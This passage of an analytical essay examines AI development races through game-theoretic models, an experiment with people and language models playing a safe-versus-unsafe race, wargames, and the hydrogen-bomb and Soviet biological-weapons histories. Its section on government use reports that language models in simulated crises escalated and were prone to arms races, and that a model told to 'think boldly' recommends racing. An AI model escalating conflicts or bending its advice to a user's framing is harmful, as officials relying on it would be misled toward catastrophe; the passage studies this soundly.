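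The two borders do not move, but in the middle region the lag now determines whether pacing can last. The figures below use the illustrative case with a 30% discount rate.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | Any |

More patient developers can tolerate a longer lag. At a discount rate of 25%, the limit for a hazard of 0.15 rises from 1.8 to about 2.4 years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

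Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version at every lag and hazard, including hazards above 0.25. The developers start level, and if one is sure to race, its capability alone determines the danger. The other would lose profit by slowing down and make nobody safer. In the version without a lag, Fudenberg and Koh rule out universal racing at high hazards because they require each plan to make sense from every position, including that of a developer with a head start. With hidden progress, they require only that neither side would gain by changing its plan at the outset. Transparency can make a pause possible, but both sides still have to coordinate on it.

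Better monitoring can even do harm. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each developer also thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.

In one of their examples, racing carries an extreme hazard of 1 per year, and even a one in twelve chance that the rival is reasonable can be enough for both to stop, depending on how long news of the other's actions takes to arrive on average. If it takes three years, the two can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes one year, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and a year's wait is short enough to be tempting. At six months a stop becomes possible again, because a developer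 can risk stopping first and expect a reasonable rival to follow soon. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore undermine a joint stop before they make it safe for one side to stop first. The result may not hold for a pause that either side can end, since both could then stop on a trial basis.

### What a common rule would change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between a race and coordinated development. In the model, three AI companies go through a "takeoff" that begins with a system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of accumulation cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

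When the companies race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint value, the share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. That share is enough to finish the takeoff because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after 69 months the companies have nearly 2,900 times as much. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1% under the common rule and 54% in the race.

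Two forces make the race faster than the common rule. The first is competition for commercial leadership, in which a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is that a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three, but each company counts only its own third of the loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan removes each force in turn.

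| Forces at work | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the gap that comes from the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91%. If the companies already count all of the danger they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average is 65%. The two shares differ so much because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from winning the contest, were three times as large.

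These shares don't measure how strong the contest is in reality, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. The length of the takeoff and the 75% risk are also inputs, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), whose proposals are tentative, according to its subtitle. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range. When the race carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the average share due to the contest drops from 65% to 44%. At the 5% to 10% risk that AI researchers typically give in surveys, impatience and shared danger would be enough to make companies race at least as hard as Gan assumes, even without a contest.

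In the model, one company can also lower the risk substantially by slowing down alone, so it cannot excuse its speed by saying that restraint would change nothing. If one of the three drops to the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction of 18 percentage points is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of it comes from the careful company no longer adding its own danger, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not react. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to 0.06% would not last, however, because each would gain by speeding up again. For a similar reason, Gan finds that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

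In Gan's model, each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish such a rival, which is why they can sustain pacing without a regulator.

### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their central point about timing applies to them, because a government, like a company, is deterred from cheating only if it expects its rival to respond before the cheating gives it an advantage.

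The borders at 0.10 and 0.25 do not apply to governments, even roughly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers lose only their future profits in a disaster. A government that also counted the lives of its citizens would be more willing to pace, while one that feared domination would be less willing. More importantly, nobody ever wins in the model. A developer with a lead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can always respond. If the first side to reach superintelligence could disarm the other (premise 2), a side that cheated might get there before the other responded, and a lag of 1.8 years would be far too long.

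Gan's common rule does not carry over to competition between countries either, because nobody can impose it on both countries the way a government can impose it on its own companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader's companies adopted the 0.06% rule while the follower raced, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

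The leader can still slow down a good deal without losing its lead. At 2.5%, its takeoff would last about 38 months instead of 18, but it would still finish first, and the worldwide chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 57%. The leader has this much room because, in Gan's calibration, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Gan derived the 81% from this 12-month estimate, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the model doesn't provide independent evidence that a follower would be so slow.

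A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%, so the leader can get nearly all the benefit without an agreement. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, for instance by using its own to defend against the other's. If the follower's takeoff continues to the end, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, so the case for pausing alone depends heavily on what the first country to finish can do about the other's AI.

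A longer pause needs an agreement. For each country, Gan values a mutual pause at 2.5, a secret breakout that succeeds at 3.2, a race at 1, and waiting while the other goes ahead at 0.6. These values create a prisoner's dilemma. If a country is caught cheating in time, the other restarts its own development and the cheater gets 1. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

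Keeping that chance at 32% gets harder every month. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if after a year and 5.7 months if after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32 of a planned 36, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign.

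An agreement is harder to keep between countries that are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, the two could never begin a pause, although they could at half that cost. Even where an agreement is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and staff, not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. That risk could make either government refuse inspections it could easily afford.

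Extreme danger has opposite effects in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it makes pacing last at any lag, because even a single racer creates the full danger and so gains nothing by cheating. In Gan's model, one racing country can be less dangerous than two. When a full race carries an 80% risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would keep waiting, because restarting would make things worse. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. In Gan's calibration, the threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then last only until about month 10.

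How urgent it is to catch a cheat also depends on what the cheat would gain. Gan assumes that a follower gains a strategic advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. Yet in the same calibration, if the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends, the leader still completes its takeoff first, at about month 40. In that case, a breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because the follower wouldn't win a decisive advantage that goes to whoever finishes first.

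## Experiments with people and language models playing a development race

The players in these models work out their best move and then make it. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers race each other for money, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on how they played. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence.

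### The rules and the predictions

Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move advanced it 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. A hundred units were worth £2. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

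Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

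The simplest predictions are for players who make the same move in every round. The table shows how many units one such player can expect.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is below about 52%, only unsafe play is stable, because a player whose rival is safe gains by switching to unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, safe and unsafe play are both stable, and above 92% only safe play is. The 60% and 90% groups were therefore both in a trust dilemma. In the 60% group, a player should play safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will too, while in the 90% group 3% is enough. The 10% group had no dilemma, since two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones.

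These predictions change once players can respond to each other. Always playing safe is never stable, because a rival can play unsafe once, play safe from then on and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single unsafe move carries a 10% risk of a setback and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. The stable strategy at that maximum risk is to begin safe and then copy the rival's last move. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the stable strategies all begin with an unsafe move.

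### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The table compares the results from the simulation's main setting with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves in the simulation | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. They had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, would affect how often they played unsafe, but it did not. In this experiment, people did not hold back even when the danger was big enough to make restraint the better choice. This result fits poorly with the analyses in which a state stops once it judges disaster to be bad enough.

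In the 10% group, unsafe play was better whatever the rival did, but people still chose safe more than a third of the time. This also counts against the view that a dominant strategy determines what people do.

People played unsafe more often in the 10% group than in the other two, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. The simulation resembles the human results only with a lot of noise. In its best-fitting version, when a player sees a strategy earning 50 units more than their own, they copy it only 62% of the time.

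The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. The odds of playing unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one, which is like going from a 50% chance to about 70%. People therefore tended to follow a rival into danger, as states supposedly must under the inevitability argument, but they also tended to follow a rival back to safety. Fudenberg and Koh's joint pacing depends on responses of that kind.

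### Does being behind make people reckless?

When both players had just played safe, each further step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%. The paper's title comes from this result, which agrees with the formal models in which the trailing side takes more risk than the leader.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers found the effect while exploring the data after their registered predictions had failed. It is statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) in a regression that includes each player's first move, but not in the same regression without it (*p* = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Some pairs were also more reckless than others throughout, which can look like one player reacting to the other.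 The type of regression the researchers had registered in advance accounts for such differences between pairs, and in it neither the rival's last move nor being behind quite reaches significance.

Whatever effect exists may also partly reflect the payoffs rather than a fear of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play unsafe and earn an extra 1.4 units every round without expecting a penalty.

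### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models played the same game against copies of themselves. Five of the seven were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also responded differently to danger. The table gives the share of unsafe moves over whole races for the five smaller models.

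| Model | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

At each risk level, some people almost always played safe and others almost always played unsafe, while how often each model played safe stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two across all its races.

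An extreme policy can be a good one. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the best that two cooperating players can do. But it was playing against a copy of itself, and a copy is unusually easy to coordinate with.

An instruction could easily change the models' play, which was their clearest difference from people. Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to risk-loving. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the average share stayed between 49% and 62% at every level of risk appetite.

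Position in the race affected how some models played, but not others. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told to be bold, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this was because the players in front were the ones that had already taken risks. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of position.

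It is not clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story raised its share of unsafe moves from zero to as much as a third. Stronger models probably do better on such a test, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model understands the game.

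### When governments ask a model

These differences would matter if officials used language models to decide how to respond to a rival, which is a realistic prospect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of simulated military decisions, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta because all three companies had contracts with the US Defense Department.

Suppose a government faces the trust dilemma described earlier, in which it should pause if its rival is more likely than not to pause, and asks a model to play the rival. GPT-5-nano was careful 83% of the time, which would suggest that the government should pause. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was careful 17% of the time, which would suggest that it should race. Neither model played like the people in the experiment, let alone like China's leaders. Consulting more copies of the same model would add little, because they would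 mostly give the same answer, whereas ten officials might disagree. An official who already wanted to race could also get the model to recommend it by telling it to think boldly.

Other simulations suggest that language models may escalate conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first, and all were prone to arms races. But models do not all give the same advice. In a simulated crisis over Taiwan described in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the human playing the United States began the economic contest by sanctioning Communist Party members. One model made the same choice, while another halved semiconductor exports to China.

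*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which two countries sign an arms control agreement and then each rely on their own model to make decisions. Because nobody can yet verify that an advanced model won't recommend a catastrophic escalation, the paper concludes that no such agreement could realistically be enforced if today's models were used this way. This conclusion is too strong as long as officials can reject a model's advice. But the inability to verify models does add a difficulty to premise 5, because inspectors who could count every chip in a data centre would still not know what the other country's model would recommend.

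### From a £2 prize to a national decision

The stakes in the experiment were tiny, and people may be more careful when they are deciding for a country. A bigger problem is that the difference between defeat and disaster was only about 5% of the prize for winning. A winner who avoided a setback got a little over 100 units, a careful player who lost to an unsafe rival got about 5, and a winner who had a setback got nothing. The experiment therefore builds in something close to premise 4, and its payoffs don't match those of people who regard extinction as far worse than coming second.

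The setback also affected only the winner, whereas a loss of control would harm everyone. Extending it to the loser would change little, because the loser had almost nothing left to lose. In a better test, a setback would take away something both players had before the race began, such as their £2 fee.

Players couldn't talk, make promises or agree on inspections, all of which might have led them to play more safely. But they saw every move their rival made and knew the exact risk, and no government has information that good about a rival's AI programme. Players also couldn't stop racing, because even a safe move took a company a step forward and every race ended in a win or a tie. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would agree not to race, only how carefully they do it.

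Wargames resemble the real decision more closely but provide less measurable evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* relies on what facilitators observed over four years and 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act as states and AI companies. The game had all players set out to develop radically transformative AI, so the races that followed were partly a product of its rules.

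RAND has run a larger series. According to its researcher Rich Girven, policymakers, technologists and others have played 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, to prepare for a crisis rather than predict one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of one scenario. The players, acting as advisers to the US president, learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

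Players often wanted to invest more and relax energy regulations. Their other advice depended on what they already believed. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

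They had all heard the same news about the Chinese programme but disagreed over premises 2 and 4, so a rival's decision to race did not by itself force them to follow. The scenario included premise 3 as a fact. Because everyone was advising Washington, the exercise could not show how Beijing would have answered an offer to slow down.

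## The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons as historical tests

The players in RAND's exercise had to accept as fact that the rival had decided to race. During the Cold War, two American presidents had to guess what the Soviet Union would do, and historians have since learned much of what it was doing. Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 because the Soviet Union could build one too. In November 1969, Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

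### The advisers who wanted to hold back

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. At the end of the Second World War, most American atomic scientists had estimated that this would take four or five years, and the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that officials were still shocked because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

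On 5 October, Lewis Strauss proposed replying with a "quantum jump" to a weapon physicists called the Super. He was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Super, or hydrogen bomb, would use a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, and physicists expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful. Nobody yet knew how to build one. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for it too, along with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

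The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for their opinion. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse such an effort. The same report asked for more atomic weapons for the battlefield and for work on "boosting" fission bombs with a little fusion fuel, so the members did not object to nuclear weapons in general.

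The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They argued that its power had no upper limit, so it might become a weapon of genocide, and that this danger outweighed any military advantage. They answered the objection that the Russians might build it anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Russians ever used the weapon, the United States could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the Super. Their case therefore holds even if premise 3, that the rival will press on, is true. They rejected premise 4 because they thought the United States could live with coming second.

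The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the American promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a "solemn pledge" not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and they thought it could work without inspectors. A country would have to test the bomb to know that it worked, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from a distance, as the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test. If the Soviet Union broke the pledge, the United States could rely on its atomic bombs while it caught up.

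### Why Truman went ahead

Supporters of the Super replied that the Russians were bound to succeed eventually. As York summarises their view, holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also thought that developing the Super was morally no different from developing any other weapon.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, which is premise 4. They added that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it, which is premise 3. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked Oppenheimer and Conant why the Russians would follow an American example. According to Bundy,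 neither ever produced a solid reason.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met Secretary of State Acheson, the secretary of defence, and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed building the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. They all nodded, and he said, "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. Knowing that the Russians could build the bomb was enough to settle the matter because he had already accepted that they would if they could, and that the United States must not be second.

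Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, building the weapon or renouncing it alone. Fermi and Rabi's idea amounted to a third option, a ban on thermonuclear tests, but nobody presented it to Truman. The ban would have let both countries continue theoretical work, and it would not have required the Soviets to accept inspections, which Stalin would never have allowed. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain the idea further.

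Secrecy was one reason for this. Truman wanted to decide before the public could debate the question, and George Kennan, a senior State Department planner working on it, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. Another reason was that the Soviet Union had rejected a 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control atomic energy. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any less binding plan would cause too much dissent in Washington to win approval in time. Officials who insisted on complete control therefore never considered whether detecting tests might be enough.

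Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, privately urged Acheson to try for a ban before the first test, but by then the project had too much support to stop. Technical success had also changed minds, since people find it easier to give up a weapon that may not work. Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that the committee would hardly have written in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what physicists learned by early 1951.

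Neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the weapon, so this case didn't test premise 5, that nobody could check an agreement.

Truman also had domestic political reasons to go ahead. McMahon had hinted that Congress would react badly to a refusal, and Bundy argues that any president who held back alone would have suffered severe political damage if the Russians then appeared to make a breakthrough. So, contrary to premise 6, the president was not choosing simply for the country.

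### What waiting would have cost

Strauss believed the decision had come just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed the first American one by less than a year. The two countries tested very different devices.

| Date | Country | Test | Power in millions of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true superbomb | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 |
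| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A fission bomb with some fusion fuel | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a superbomb that aircraft could carry with little change | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb | A few |

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of any size. The Soviet device of August 1953 did not use this idea. It was slightly weaker than King, which used no fusion, though the biographical site sakharov.space calls it the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The real gap between the two countries was therefore three years, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) also points out.

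York estimated what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Russians had ignored it. He assumed the United States would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and started a crash programme in response. Better computers and research on boosted fission bombs would have helped, so he expected an American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Russians would still have tested theirs in November 1955, leaving the United States between two months ahead and five months behind. A delay of a few months would have mattered little, since a country needs years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and the United States had more capacity to produce weapons.

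York thought it more likely that the Russians would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The Mike test had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues about how that design worked. That would be another case of a leader speeding up its rival, as Katzke and Futerman expect with AI. But Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* leaves open whether Soviet physicists found the decisive idea on their own. If they did, York's worst case becomes more likely, though his conclusion that the United States could safely have waited still holds.

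York's scenario falls short of a full pause, because the United States would have kept its theorists at work, its boosting programme and its atomic bombs. It would have given up very little of what it needed to catch up. The estimate also depends on the warning provided by the Russian test of August 1953. If the Russians had skipped that test and revealed nothing until November 1955, and the Americans had then needed 33 months, the time from Truman's decision to the Mike test, they would have been nearly three years behind.

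The Soviet Union was three years behind the United States after Mike, and had earlier lived through four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs. It survived and caught up. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be decisive, but these leads in nuclear weapons were not. This counts against premise 2 for nuclear weapons, and against the Joint Chiefs' claim that second place would be intolerable.

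Premise 3 fits this history much better. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm's group began work on a Soviet hydrogen bomb in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision. The group included Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident. In a passage that the online encyclopedia EncycloSearch quotes, Sakharov wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have exploited it in either case. He also dismissed the idea of an agreement like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed.

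In terms of the four games, Sakharov thought that Stalin preferred racing alone to a mutual pause, so an American pause would not have brought a Soviet one. Sakharov was 28 in January 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view of Stalin's preferences is an informed guess. But according to Physics Today, he justified his own work by the danger of an American monopoly, just as American physicists justified theirs by the danger of a Soviet one. People with that motive could accept a mutual pause if they trusted it to hold.

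Sakharov's judgement also applies only to Stalin, who died in March 1953. York thought there was a small chance, well below 50 percent, that American restraint would have delayed the hydrogen bomb until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it. The two countries did ban atmospheric tests in 1963, without inspectors, and the ban had lasted almost twenty years when Bundy wrote. But both already had the hydrogen bomb by 1963.

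A state can also be wrong about whether its rival is racing at all. The United States made the atomic bomb a top priority in 1941 partly because it feared that Hitler would get one first, which Bundy calls a "false fear". By the summer of 1943, British scientists had learned that Germany would not succeed. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) recounts that they made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not believe what they were told. Intelligence about the German project also helped persuade Stalin to resume nuclear research in 1942, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history of the Soviet bomb. The German project was nowhere near producing a bomb, yet it helped prompt two other countries to build one, a precedent that bears on proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI.

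### Nixon stops alone

Biological weapons spread disease among people, animals or crops. By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing them, and *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having just reached fruition when Nixon ended it. His decision followed the first thorough presidential review of the subject. Truman had never ordered a comparable review of the hydrogen bomb.

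In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and confine itself to defensive research. He reasoned that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could start global epidemics and harm future generations. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, renamed the effort "The Biological Research Program". The United States destroyed its stockpile within about three years.

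Nixon hoped that other countries would follow the American example, but his decision did not depend on it. This was much what Oppenheimer's majority had advised Truman to do. The United States still had its nuclear arsenal, so it could deter a biological attack without biological weapons of its own. In terms of the four games, pausing was the better choice whatever the rival did. In that case, Premise 3 could be entirely true without giving the United States a reason to race.

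Nixon also endorsed a British draft of a treaty to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, they dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

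### The secret Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, Leitenberg told Congress, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the factories could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the workforce at 65,000.

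This expansion was not an automatic reaction to a rival. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, but in the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military reportedly considered closing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the programme's revival largely to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and a general, Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind. He reportedly said that the Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

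Soviet scientists told the leadership that the United States was doing similar work, although the Americans had just stopped. The American government may have helped them make this case. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent told Soviet intelligence that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

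Historians are unsure how much harm the messages did. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who thought the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet planners had other motives, including fear of China and a belief that the United States led in strategic weapons. A way to prove that the American programme had ended would have removed only one of Ovchinnikov's arguments.

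Inspections might have mattered more as a deterrent. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the factors behind the Soviet decision. The programme operated behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as part of the ordinary biotechnology industry. Western governments got their first inside account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention came into force.

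Discovery didn't end the programme either. British and American officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed, and his military officials habitually lied to him as well. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered an end to the work, but he left the responsible officers in their posts, and the defence ministry kept its institutes running. Premise 6 failed in Moscow too, because Yeltsin wanted to comply with the treaty but could not make his officials do so.

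In September 1992 Russia promised to admit British and American visitors to its military laboratories, but talks on the details collapsed in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Foreign aid programmes gave outsiders access to the former civilian sites, where they could confirm that the staff had moved to legitimate work.

The Soviet violation is a better precedent than Versailles for the National Institute for Public Policy's warning that China would cheat. It shows that a great power can break an unverified treaty on a large scale for many years. Because the treaty had no inspectors, the violation doesn't show whether a treaty with them would also have failed.

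### What the violation gained

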